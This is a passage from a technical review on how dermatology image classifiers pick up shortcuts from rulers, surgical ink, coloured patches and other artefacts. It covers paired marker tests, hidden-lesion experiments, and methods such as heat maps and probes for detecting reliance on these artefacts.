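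However, these 260 images may not represent rulers in general. If Pahde and colleagues' search started from examples that a network associated with melanoma, it would tend to find similar rulers. They also label "piano-like" rulers separately, so the 260 may be mostly rulers of one style, perhaps from one clinic.

The larger count could change the conclusion. If the 260 are among the 3,445, and the other 3,185 ruler images contain melanomas at the ordinary rate of 18%, the odds ratio for all rulers would be about 1.4. Wegley and colleagues do not break their counts down by diagnosis, so it is not yet known whether the true figure is nearer to 1.4 or to 25. Some of the 3,445 may also be mistakes, because a network drew the first outlines of the rulers and people corrected them where necessary. The public files combine hair and rulers in one type of mask, so anyone who wants to tabulate rulers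 against diagnosis will have to separate them first.

Some artefacts are associated with benign lesions. Pahde and colleagues write that band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a network could learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign and miss a melanoma next to one. Rane and colleagues also found correlations of 0.22 between a red tint and nevi, and 0.16 between reflections and benign keratoses.

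### Repeating the count in each clinic

Pooled counts don't show whether rulers are linked to clinicians' suspicion of cancer or only to the clinic where the image was taken. Suppose that 320 of the 1,000 invented images come from a melanoma centre, where half the lesions are malignant and staff measure three quarters of all lesions, whatever they look like. The other 680 come from a screening clinic with 40 cancers and no rulers. The pooled table is the same as before, with an odds ratio of 8.5. But in the melanoma centre, 120 of the 160 malignant lesions and 120 of the 160 benign ones have a ruler, so the odds ratio there is 1.

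When there are many clinics, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines them without mixing their images:

sum of (malignant with ruler × benign without ÷ clinic total) ÷ sum of (benign with ruler × malignant without ÷ clinic total)

In this example it is also 1. A network trained on the pooled images could still learn to use the ruler, but removing the ruler might achieve little, since the network can also identify the clinic from the camera.

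The ISIC 2019 training set needs this check. It combines 12,413 images from Barcelona with two other collections, one of which, HAM10000, has 10,015 images. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) describes the Barcelona images, which doctors took with three cameras between 2010 and 2016. About 20% have a dark frame. If these frames were the same as Wegley and colleagues' dark corners, about half of the images from the other two collections would need to have dark corners, which would make them a good clue to the source. But the definitions probably differ, since a slightly shaded corner is not necessarily a dark frame. An auditor needs the same people to count markers in every clinic's images, using the same rules.

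### Checking the training and test sets

The full Barcelona collection has 18,946 images of 5,583 lesions, an average of more than three each. Splitting such a collection image by image would put many lesions on both sides of the split. The Stanford group avoided this by keeping linked images together, and Hernández-Pérez and colleagues provide an identifier for each lesion so that users can do the same. Datasets can also overlap. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei found that some images in a public benchmark were also in their training data, and removed them from the training data before using the benchmark.

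The auditor should then produce the artefact tables separately for each split. If the tables are similar, the test cannot reveal a shortcut. If they are very different, the test score will partly reflect the change in artefacts.

Small counts are also a problem. Rane and colleagues set aside a tenth of their images for testing, which would include about 26 of the 260 labelled rulers. If 85% of those are beside melanomas, only four are beside anything else. That is far too few to estimate how often a ruler causes a false alarm, even in a test set of 2,459 images. An auditor who finds this out before training can still put more of the rare combinations into the test set.

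### Training with the lesion hidden

An inventory covers only the artefacts that someone thought to list. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues instead hid the lesion to see how well a network could diagnose it from the rest of the picture. They trained a network on each version of the images and tested it on images altered in the same way, repeating each experiment ten times. They first trained and tested within the ISIC collection, then trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas.

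| What the network saw | AUC on ISIC | AUC on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out along its outline | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Black rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Rectangle of at least 250 × 250 pixels | 0.711 | 0.715 |

Blacking out the lesion removes its colours and internal structure but leaves its shape. A rectangle also hides the border, but its size still shows roughly how large the lesion is. The last step was meant to hide the size too, by covering 70% of each 299 by 299 pixel image with a 250 by 250 pixel square.

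A network given images that showed none of the lesion thus kept more than half of its advantage over chance. As a control, the researchers trained and tested a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.5, the value expected from chance. They concluded that artefacts and other biases in the datasets probably explained the first network's performance. Networks given maps of the structures that dermatologists look for inside a lesion did worse than those given only the surrounding skin. This suggests that networks may not diagnose as dermatologists do, although the ISIC maps are not very detailed.

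Bissoto and colleagues found it shocking that the network's score of 0.711 was higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved in a separate study. The comparison is weak because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, and the network had trained on images from the same collection as its test images.

### Other explanations for the result

The large square did not hide all information about lesion size. Where a lesion needed a bigger rectangle, the researchers kept the bigger one, so the largest lesions remained recognisable. The square also moved with the lesion. If a lesion's centre was 75 pixels from the left edge, part of the square fell outside the picture, and it covered 56% of the image instead of 70%.

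A 2020 study by Bissoto and colleagues offers a way to estimate how much this mattered. They replaced everything outside the black rectangle with the same average background, so the images differed only in the rectangle's size and position. A network still reached an AUC of 0.670 with rectangles fitted to the lesions, compared with the 0.598 given earlier for the large ones. The 0.670 matches the figure for the 157 dermatologists, which is another reason not to read much into the comparison with them. The 0.598 is 0.098 above chance, which suggests that the rectangle alone could account for nearly half of the 0.211 by which the hidden-lesion network beat chance.

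They also found that networks trained with hidden lesions grouped images by the lesion's size and its position in the frame, which depends on the photographer rather than the disease. One even grouped images containing patches that were hidden from it, because the lesions in them were all towards the left.

Some of the information in the visible skin may also be medical. Dermatologists consider the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and a network may be able to guess some of this from wrinkles, sun damage or hair. Bissoto and colleagues mention these factors in their 2019 article, but thought it unlikely that medical information remained, because dermatologists' checklists, which cover the lesion, had nothing left to score. In the Barcelona training set, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues give an average age of 43.4 for nevi and 60.5 for melanomas, with a standard deviation of 16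 years in each group. If the ages are normally distributed, age alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.78. A network would do worse because it would have to estimate age from a strip of skin, and the age gap may be different in the ISIC images used in the experiment. Still, age could explain a good part of the result without any rulers.

Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected to the rectangles because shape is so important in diagnosis, and they wanted masks that preserved it. They trained networks on the 10,015 images in HAM10000. Accuracy was 82.2% with whole images, 80.88% with masks alone, and between 80.06% and 81.7% with masks applied to the images. Because the masks made so little difference, Trivedi and colleagues also suspected spurious correlations.

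Trivedi and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The four networks that saw only masks had exactly the same accuracy, although the masks differed greatly. This would happen if each network gave every image the same label. Most lesions in HAM10000 are benign, so labelling every image "benign" would give a high accuracy but an AUC of 0.5. They report only accuracy for these tests, which can't rule this out. The 2019 experiment had already included a mask that kept the lesion's shape. On ISIC, replacing it with a rectangle lowered the AUC from 0.773 to 0.771, far less than the variation between runs, so using rectangles can't explain the result.

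A more serious limitation is that hiding the lesion forces a network to use the rest of the image. The experiment measures how much diagnostic information the surroundings contain, and a network given the whole image may use much less of it. When Bissoto and colleagues left the lesion visible and replaced only the background, the AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815, less than half the drop they found when the large square covered the lesion.

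## Testing a trained classifier with markers added and removed

To find out how much a trained classifier relies on a marker, a tester can add the marker to an image or remove it, leave the lesion unchanged, and see whether the diagnosis changes. The test requires neither the training data nor access to the network's inner workings, so outsiders can run it on a commercial product. Dermatologists at the University of Heidelberg have run it twice on the same product, first with surgical ink and then with scale bars.

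### The paired test

The tester can photograph the lesion before and after drawing on the skin, paste a marker into a clean image, or erase one from an image that already has it. The test then goes in this order:

1. Fix the threshold before scoring any images, preferably at the value that clinics use.
2. Run both images of every lesion through the classifier.
3. Count the diagnoses that change, separately for benign and malignant lesions and in each direction.
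4. Check whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.
5. Calculate the average change in score for each class.

The usual tool for step 4 is McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results. Let *b* be the number of nevi that the classifier calls benign without the marker and malignant with it, and *c* the number that change the other way. The test ignores nevi whose diagnosis stays the same. If the marker has no effect, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. For large numbers the tester calculates

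χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When few diagnoses change, it is better to work out the coin-toss probability directly. Five changes in the same direction give *p* = 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, and six give 0.031. The test therefore can't reach the usual 5% level with fewer than six changed diagnoses.

The direction of the change matters because a classifier's answer can change even without a marker. A 2026 poster by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, measured how often this happens with Moleanalyzer-Pro, the commercial CNN that the Heidelberg group also used in its marker tests. They took 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions, photographing each lesion again with the camera rotated, at a different zoom, or with nothing deliberately changed. The diagnosis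 changed in 7.5% of the repeat images, and the score moved up or down by an average of 0.102.

Photographic variation of this kind should change about as many diagnoses in one direction as in the other, so McNemar's test allows for it. A raw count of changed diagnoses and an average that ignores direction do not, so step 5 requires the signed change, which is the score with the marker minus the score without it. Pasting a marker into an existing image avoids this variation because all the other pixels stay the same.

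Step 5 treats the classes separately because a marker can raise a program's accuracy on one and lower it on the other. If a ruler adds 0.2 to every score, the program flags some nevi as melanomas but also catches some melanomas it had missed. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the overall accuracy might hardly change.

### Surgical ink

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple dye, before cutting it out. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and her colleagues in Heidelberg, tested whether this ink affects the commercial CNN, trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, without ink and then with it. The counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

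| | Without ink | With ink |
|---|---|---|
| Nevi called malignant, of 107 | 17 | 58 |
| Melanomas called malignant, of 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 |

With ink, the program raised 41 more false alarms and detected one more melanoma. The share of its malignant results that were correct fell from 56% (22 of 39) without ink to 28% (23 of 81) with it.

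These totals don't show how many nevi changed in each direction, but at most 17 could have stopped being false alarms, because only 17 were false alarms without ink. In that case, 58 others must have become false alarms, and χ² would still be 41² ÷ 75, or about 22, far above 3.84. Photographic variation can't explain the result either. At the rate that Zimmermann and colleagues measured, about eight of the 107 nevi would change diagnosis between two unmarked photographs, and not all in the same direction.

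The AUC fell far less than the specificity. The ink raised most of the scores, so many nevi crossed the threshold, but melanomas still mostly scored above nevi. A clinic that marked every lesion could recover much of the lost specificity by raising its threshold. But real clinics mark only some lesions, so the program has to rank inked nevi against uninked melanomas. Neither AUC in the table includes such comparisons, so both probably overstate how well the program would rank a mixed set of images.

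This is much stronger evidence than the Stanford group's remark about rulers, because the lesions are the same in both sets of images. The specificity also recovered when the researchers cropped out the ink. The reason the program responds to ink is less certain. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training, which would make it the same kind of shortcut as the ruler. But some melanomas contain blue areas, and a network trained to associate those with melanoma might respond to purple ink even if none of its training images contained any. Repeating the test with ink of another colour, such as green, would help distinguish the two explanations.

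### Scale bars

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) retested the program after its training set had grown to more than 150,000 images. They took a clean image of each of 130 lesions and made six copies, digitally adding a scale bar of a different design, from different manufacturers, to each copy. Including the clean images, the test set had 910 images.

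On the clean images, the program correctly identified 20 of 23 melanomas (a sensitivity of 87.0%) and 94 of 107 nevi (a specificity of 87.9%). Four of the six designs lowered the specificity significantly, with a reported range of 0% to 43.9%. These figures must be the resulting specificities, since a decrease of 0% could not be significant. The program therefore mistook 60 of the 107 nevi for melanomas with the least harmful of these four designs and all 107 with the most harmful, compared with 13 on the clean images.

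Sensitivity was between 87.0% and 95.7% across the designs, so the program missed at least one melanoma with each. With the worst design, it classified every nevus as malignant and a melanoma as benign, so it was less accurate than if it had classified every lesion as malignant.

Two designs also lowered the AUC significantly, from 0.953 to 0.848 and 0.520. A bar that added the same amount to every score would leave the AUC unchanged. At an AUC of 0.520, the program could barely tell melanomas from nevi, even though the lesions' pixels were still in the image. Its scores may have bunched near the top of the scale, where small differences between them would no longer reflect the disease. At least two of the designs that lowered specificity did not significantly lower the AUC, so their effect was closer to that of the ink.

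The program does not seem to have used the bars to judge size. If it had, the bars should have lowered the scores of small nevi. With the worst design, all 107 nevi scored above the threshold, and they can hardly all have been large.

### Why some designs do more harm

The differences between designs most likely come from the training images. If images with one manufacturer's bars came mostly from clinics that see many melanomas, and images with another's came mostly from clinics that photograph every mole, the network could have learned a different association for each.

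Some designs may also be more visible than others. When a program shrinks the picture, a long bar with heavy ticks stays visible, but a thin one may blur into the skin. A bar close to the lesion could also be mistaken for part of it.

Testing finished designs can't separate these possibilities, because the designs differ in several ways at once. A better experiment would change one property at a time. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, did this for blur, colour and lighting. They controlled each artefact with a single number, increased it gradually, and measured how the accuracy of two CNNs changed. The same could be done for the length, darkness and position of a scale bar. Size does seem to matter for at least one other artefact, as Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) describe earlier work in which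 dark corners that filled much of the image biased networks towards melanoma.

### How far the Heidelberg results apply

The lack of a significant change in sensitivity is only weak evidence that scale bars don't cause missed cancers, because the studies had only 23 melanomas. Each melanoma accounts for 4.3 percentage points of sensitivity. McNemar's test needs at least six changes to reach significance, so a scale bar would have had to reduce the number of melanomas caught from 20 to 14, and the sensitivity from 87.0% to 60.9%, before the fall could be significant. If a bar really did make the program miss one in ten of the melanomas it would otherwise catch, a study of this size would have at most about a 2% chance of detecting that. Roughly 80 melanomas would be needed for an 80% chance.

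The two studies may not be independent either. Both have 107 nevi and 23 melanomas and share a trial registration number, so the lesions are probably the same. If so, the program's results on the clean images changed between the studies. It caught 22 melanomas and cleared 90 nevi in the first, and caught 20 and cleared 94 in the second. The company had added training images in the meantime. A marker test applies only to the version tested, so it has to be repeated after each update.

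A pasted copy of a scale bar is often nearly identical to the original, because many scale bars are overlays that software draws onto the picture. A physical ruler is harder to imitate because it casts a shadow, reflects light, presses on the skin and may lie partly under the gel. A network might respond to some of these features, or to the sharp edges of a pasted copy, which no real photograph contains. Pewton and colleagues made two versions of their artificial dark corners, one plain black and one with a blurred edge that fades into the skin. Testers could do the same with rulers. If the crude and realistic versions give similar results, the realism probably doesn't matter much. The ink study avoids this problem because it used real ink.

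Winkler has received honoraria from FotoFinder, the company that sells Moleanalyzer-Pro. The results are damaging to the program, so any bias in its favour may have affected the recommendations more than the measurements. Both studies advise doctors to keep markers out of the images, although the scale-bar study allows for measures that counteract the effect. A critic with no ties to FotoFinder might have put more responsibility on the company to fix its program.

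The baseline performance is harder to generalise. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested the same product on 373 suspicious lesions at two skin cancer clinics in Queensland, Australia. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, it caught 72 of 114 melanomas and cleared 139 of 259 other lesions, a sensitivity of 63.2% and a specificity of 53.7%. The AUC was about 0.6 at both clinics. They did not test markers, and they included only lesions that worried an experienced doctor enough to biopsy, which are harder to classify than ordinary moles. But their figures show that the number of diagnoses a marker changes will depend on the clinic. In this study, 120 of the 259 benign lesions were already false alarms, so ink could add at most 139 more. More melanomas would also score just above the threshold,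 and a marker that lowered their scores could cause them to be missed.

### Coloured patches and missed cancers

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested such a marker in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. They used 21,804 images from the ISIC Archive, some of which show oval coloured patches beside the lesion. The patches appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

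The researchers took VGG16, a standard CNN already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained only its final layers on 80% of the images. They left the layers that extract visual features unchanged, so the network could not learn new features for detecting patches. It still learned to use the patches by changing how much weight it gave to the features it already had.

They then altered the test images by removing and adding patches. To remove a patch, they cut it out and had a second network fill the hole with plausible skin, a technique called inpainting. The patch outlines sometimes left out part of the edge, which the inpainting network could use to restore the patch, so the researchers enlarged the outlines first. To add patches, they cut them out of benign images and pasted them beside malignant lesions. They discarded images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361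 of 492.

| | Before | After | Diagnoses changed | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch erased | 99.9% correct | 78.8% correct | 21.1% | 0.268 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 88.6% correct | 19.1% correct | 69.5% | 0.462 |

The network caught about 320 of the 361 cancers before the researchers added the patches and 69 afterwards. It missed 251, or 78%, of the cancers it had previously caught. Nauta and colleagues describe the 69.5% as a share of the cancers that the network had first classified correctly, but it matches 251 as a share of all 361. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 to catch more cancers, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably have given an even lower sensitivity.

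The network would therefore be most dangerous in a clinic that started to use patches on every patient.

### Checking that the edit is not to blame

Editing an image could itself change the diagnosis, because the filled-in skin might look unnatural to the network or a pasted patch might cover something important. To check for the first problem, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random ovals in test images that had no patches. Specificity rose slightly, from 53.7% to 55.9%, while sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. To check for the second, they inpainted the areas of the malignant images where they had pasted patches. The scores stayed close to the original ones, so the patches had changed the diagnoses, not the loss of the skin beneath them.

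The researchers also retrained the network on images from which they had erased all the patches, so it could not have learned to associate a patch with benign lesions. Pasting patches beside cancers still lowered its sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2% and changed 33.5% of its diagnoses. They suggest that this happened because the patches were unlike anything the network had seen in training. If so, nearly half of the 69.5% of diagnoses that changed before retraining might have changed without any shortcut.

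The same doubt applies to the scale bars. A design that lowered the specificity may have been common beside melanomas in the training images, or so rare that the program reacted to it unpredictably. The remedy depends on the cause, because removing scale bars from the training images would help if the program had learned to associate them with melanoma, but could make the problem worse if the design was unfamiliar. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial program to find out, but they could paste in an object of similar size and contrast that no clinic uses, such as a row of small triangles, and see whether it has the same effect.

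### Why an unpaired comparison is not enough

Comparing images that have a marker with different images that don't can overstate the marker's effect. Nauta and colleagues' original network correctly classified 99.9% of benign images with patches and 53.7% of those without, a difference of 46 percentage points. Yet erasing the patches lowered accuracy on the first group by only 21 points. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the lesions. The researchers suggest that patches tended to appear beside more obviously benign moles, which are easy to classify with or without a patch.

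*Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (Reimers, 2021) uses a statistical test to check whether a classifier's output depends on a feature beyond what the correct diagnosis explains. The skin classifiers it tested used asymmetry, border and the structures inside the lesion, but not the lesion's colour. They also used coloured patches, the patient's age and the colour of the skin. The finding on patches agrees with that of Nauta and colleagues. It would be less convincing on its own, because the test doesn't edit the images and the moles photographed with patches may simply look more harmless.

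The patches also inflated the network's overall specificity, which was 75.0% on the full test set. A developer could not tell from that figure alone that the network raised false alarms for nearly half of the benign lesions without a patch.

### Pasting and erasing real rulers

Few researchers have run a paired test with physical rulers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* comes closest, with rulers and plasters cut out of real test images and pasted into clean ones. A pasted ruler keeps its real texture and lighting, but not its shadow on the new skin. The paper used this test to check a repair that switched off 40 of the 512 units in the network's second-to-last layer, chosen because they responded to rulers, plasters or reddened skin. The test showed that the network was still highly sensitive to the pasted objects, a failure that could otherwise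 have been missed.

The random inpainting by Nauta and colleagues provides a smaller piece of evidence. In a few images the inpainted oval happened to cover a ruler, and the network's estimated probability of cancer fell. The researchers took this as a sign of another bias, since rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in their data. These few examples came from the images with the largest falls, so they can't show how often erasing a ruler would have this effect.

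A proper test of that kind is now much easier, because the masks from Wegley and colleagues outline the rulers in the ISIC 2019 training set. A tester could inpaint those areas and compare the classifier's scores before and after. She should enlarge the masks slightly, as Nauta and colleagues did, so that the inpainting network doesn't redraw the ruler from the ends of its ticks. She would need to leave out images used to train the classifier, because it may have memorised them. Images where the ruler touches the lesion are also better left out, because erasing the ruler would alter the lesion's border.

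### Vision-language models

Many newer systems for reading medical images are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. To run the paired test on one of these models, the tester gives it each image with an unfinished sentence about the lesion and uses the probability that the next word is "malignant" or "benign" in place of a classifier's score. The wording has to be identical for both images, since different wording can itself change the answer.

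*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies this method to Open-Flamingo, a family of small open models. The researchers added coloured dots, like the marks dermatologists make before a biopsy, to artificial images of skin, scalps and faces, and compared the model's probability of malignancy before and after. They made separate images for lighter and darker skin, which matters because purple ink stands out less on dark skin. The images contain no lesion, which isolates the effect of the dot. But a real lesion might outweigh that effect, so the experiment doesn't show how many diagnoses would change in a clinic.

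These models may hardly be using the image, a complication the older classifiers did not have. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid the lesion in 200 skin images to see whether a model would decline to give a diagnosis. In 88% of cases it gave one anyway, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The networks that Bissoto and colleagues trained with the lesion hidden had learned to use the surrounding skin, whereas this model seems more often to have fallen back on a likely-sounding answer, which is also how the researchers explain it. Such a model could pass a ruler test because, if it answers "basal cell carcinoma" whatever the image shows, adding a ruler will not change the answer. A tester therefore has to establish that the model responds to the lesion before treating its lack of response to a marker as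 reassuring.

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests for this with pairs of edited images. In one image, the researchers erase the lesion, and the model should stop reporting it. In the other, they edit a different area and leave the lesion alone, and the model should still report it. Without the second image, a model could do well by answering "no lesion" whenever it detected signs of editing. The researchers also trained a model on edited images. They used two inpainting tools for the training and two different ones for part of the testing, so that the model could not succeed just by recognising the traces of a familiar tool.

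None of these three studies pastes a ruler beside a real lesion and counts the changed diagnoses, so they don't measure how large the ruler effect is in vision-language models. That test would need little more than the Heidelberg group's method and the control edits, and the clean images and ruler masks are already public.

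## Looking inside the classifier for reliance on markers

A paired test works only for an artefact that the tester already suspects and can add or erase. A slight colour shift may go unnoticed, and hair or gel bubbles across a lesion are hard to erase without altering the lesion. In these cases researchers look at the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its diagnosis, which requires access to the network. Heat maps and similarity rankings need no artefact labels, so they can in principle reveal a marker that nobody thought to list. Probes, concept vectors and ICON, a method from August 2026, need images that people have labelled for each artefact.

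### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it influences the network's answer. The simplest kind is the gradient map. For a class such as "malignant", the program calculates the derivative ∂*y*/∂*x*, the rate at which the class's score *y* changes as the brightness *x* of one pixel increases. According to *A brief review of some artificial intelligence methods in nephrology*, such maps rely on a form of backpropagation, which works backwards from the score through the layers, as a program also does in training. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel, and the pixels with the largest derivatives get the hottest colours.

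The saliency maps in the Nature article were of this kind, but they used the network's error instead of its score. The Heidelberg group also made gradient maps for *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, and these linked the blue ink to the extra false alarms. The maps only confirmed what the group's paired photographs had already shown.

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, but a ruler covers hundreds. Suppose a network responds fully to any three ruler ticks. In a photograph with twenty ticks, fading one doesn't change the output, so the derivatives along the ruler are close to zero and the ruler appears dark on the map, even though erasing all of it could change the diagnosis.

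Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works with the network's last set of feature maps instead of its pixels. *Hierarchical Deep Learning Framework for Skin Disease and Cancer Classification Performance Enhancement* sets out the two steps. If *A* is the value of a feature map at some position, then

weight of a map = average of ∂*y*/∂*A* over all positions in the map

heat at a position = sum over all maps of (weight × *A*), or 0 if the sum is negative

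Suppose one feature map responds to irregular borders and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to ruler ticks and has a weight of 1. At the lesion's edge, the border map has a value of 4 and the ruler map 0, so the heat is 2. On the ruler, the border map has a value of 0 and the ruler map 3, so the heat is 3, and the ruler appears hotter than the lesion.

The second step blanks out anything that lowers the score. A network that associates coloured patches with benign lesions would give them a negative weight in the map for "malignant", so the map would not show them even when they cause the network to miss a cancer. A tester therefore needs to make a map for "benign" as well.

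Grad-CAM maps are also blurry. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the last feature maps of Inception v4, a successor to the Stanford group's network, are 8 by 8, so each cell covers an area about 37 pixels across. That area may include both the end of a ruler and the edge of the lesion.

### Can heat maps reveal an unknown shortcut?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone maturity, knee X-rays, and dog photographs sorted by breed. They added a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then ran a form of paired test, adding the artefact to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measuring how often the answer switched to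 the artefact's class. They counted a network as relying on the artefact if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if the figure was below 10% for every artefact and class.

They made heat maps with four methods that use gradients, and compared each map with an ideal one in which only the artefact was highlighted. Their measure of similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for images that contained the hospital's initials:

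| Heat map | Hands, network relies on initials | Hands, clean network | Dogs, network relies on initials | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the initials whether or not the network relied on them. For the dogs, the plain gradient map matched the initials better in the clean network than in the one that relied on them. High-contrast lettering may produce large derivatives however the network uses it. Similarly, heat maps in Yi's X-ray study focused on printed labels, although covering the labels did not lower the AUC. A ruler highlighted in a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the ruler affects the diagnosis.

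An inspector who doesn't know about the artefact may also be looking at images that don't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' maps of ordinary hand X-rays. The guided backpropagation maps were very similar (0.75), so they wouldn't have alerted the inspector. Maps from the other three methods had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. This difference would hardly have helped, because an inspector doesn't usually have a clean network for comparison, and a map of an image without initials can't highlight them. When the artefact was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even on images that had it.

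The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw other explanations and some saw only the network's answers. Among people who had not been warned about artefacts, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 3 with heat maps and 4 without any explanation. The maps apparently made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. A warning did not lower the median rating among people with heat maps. The median fell to 2 only among people who saw scores from concept vectors, described below.

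*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a common scale for judging how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or skin images, so the four methods in the table and the images used are not the ones a dermatologist would be most likely to meet. The false alarms still matter for rulers, which are as visible as a hospital's initials.

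### Clustering the maps

Inspecting heat maps one at a time is also slow. An artefact in 1% of a collection would probably not appear at all in a sample of 50 images. A program can reduce the work by grouping the maps:

1. Make a heat map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group maps that are hot in similar places.
4. Look at a few of the original images from each group, including the small groups.

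Most lesions are near the centre of the picture, so most of the maps should be hot there. A small group of pictures whose maps are all hot along the lower edge might all contain one manufacturer's scale bar. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues clustered the maps for pictures of horses this way and found a group in which the classifier relied on a source tag printed in the corner.

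This method works well for scale bars that software draws in a fixed position. A hand-held ruler can lie at any angle on any side of the lesion, so clustering may scatter its maps across many groups, and a colour shift has no position. Clustering doesn't prevent false alarms either, so a group of maps with hot scale bars is only a reason to investigate that artefact with a paired test.

### Ranking images by similarity

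In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried several kinds of heat map to find out what their skin-lesion networks were using, but gave up on all of them. Guided backpropagation failed because the network was too complex, and the Grad-CAM maps were too coarse. They also considered methods that cover or blur part of the image and measure the change in the score. They argued that when a network chooses only between benign and malignant, blurring may have little or no effect, and an unfamiliar patch of solid colour could confuse the network and make the map highlight the wrong areas.

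They looked instead at which images the network treated as similar. Before its final decision, a network turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features. The distance between two images *a* and *b* is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists:

distance = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …)

The researchers picked a query image with an obvious artefact, such as ink or a dark corner, and ranked the other images by their distance from it. If the nearest images all had rulers but their lesions looked nothing alike, the network's features would have to contain information about rulers.

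A network trained on ordinary images did not simply group images with dark corners or ink together. It seemed to respond to oval outlines, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. Most rows of similar images contained a mixture of artefacts, lesion sizes and lesion positions. Artefacts mattered much more in a network trained on images with black rectangles over the lesions. It grouped hairy images together, and for an image with a patch, the images it ranked closest had patches of similar colours.

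The oval outlines are a useful finding because no list of artefacts would have included them. They also suggest that removing dark corners might not be enough if other objects produce a similar response. But the researchers chose the queries by hand and judged the results by eye, so someone else might have seen a different pattern in the same rows.

Counting the rulers among an image's nearest neighbours would make the method more reliable. Wegley and colleagues found rulers in 13.6% of the ISIC 2019 images, so a random set of 20 would contain about three. If 12 of the 20 images nearest to a ruler image had rulers, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The tester should leave out other photographs of the same lesion, which would be close anyway. She should also repeat the count for images without rulers that share the same clinic and diagnosis, because rulers may be common among their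 neighbours too.

Even a convincing count would show only that the features contain information about rulers. The network's last step might give that information no weight.

### Linear probes and concept vectors

Probes and concept vectors answer a narrower question about an artefact that someone has already named. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect the artefact from the numbers in one layer of the network, its activations. The tester leaves the network unchanged, passes labelled images through it and records the activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. She then fits weights *w* so that

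*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + constant

is high for images with a ruler and low for images without one. If the probe also works on images that she did not use to fit it, the layer contains information about rulers. The usual scores are accuracy or Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance.

A network may encode this information without using it. Suppose a layer has only two units, one for irregular borders and one for rulers, and the network's melanoma score is twice the activation of the border unit. A probe can detect rulers perfectly from the ruler unit, but changing it has no effect on the diagnosis. Rane and colleagues cite two studies that found this in language models. In one, probes accurately detected properties that were irrelevant to the task. In the other, removing a property from the activations often left the model's answers unchanged.

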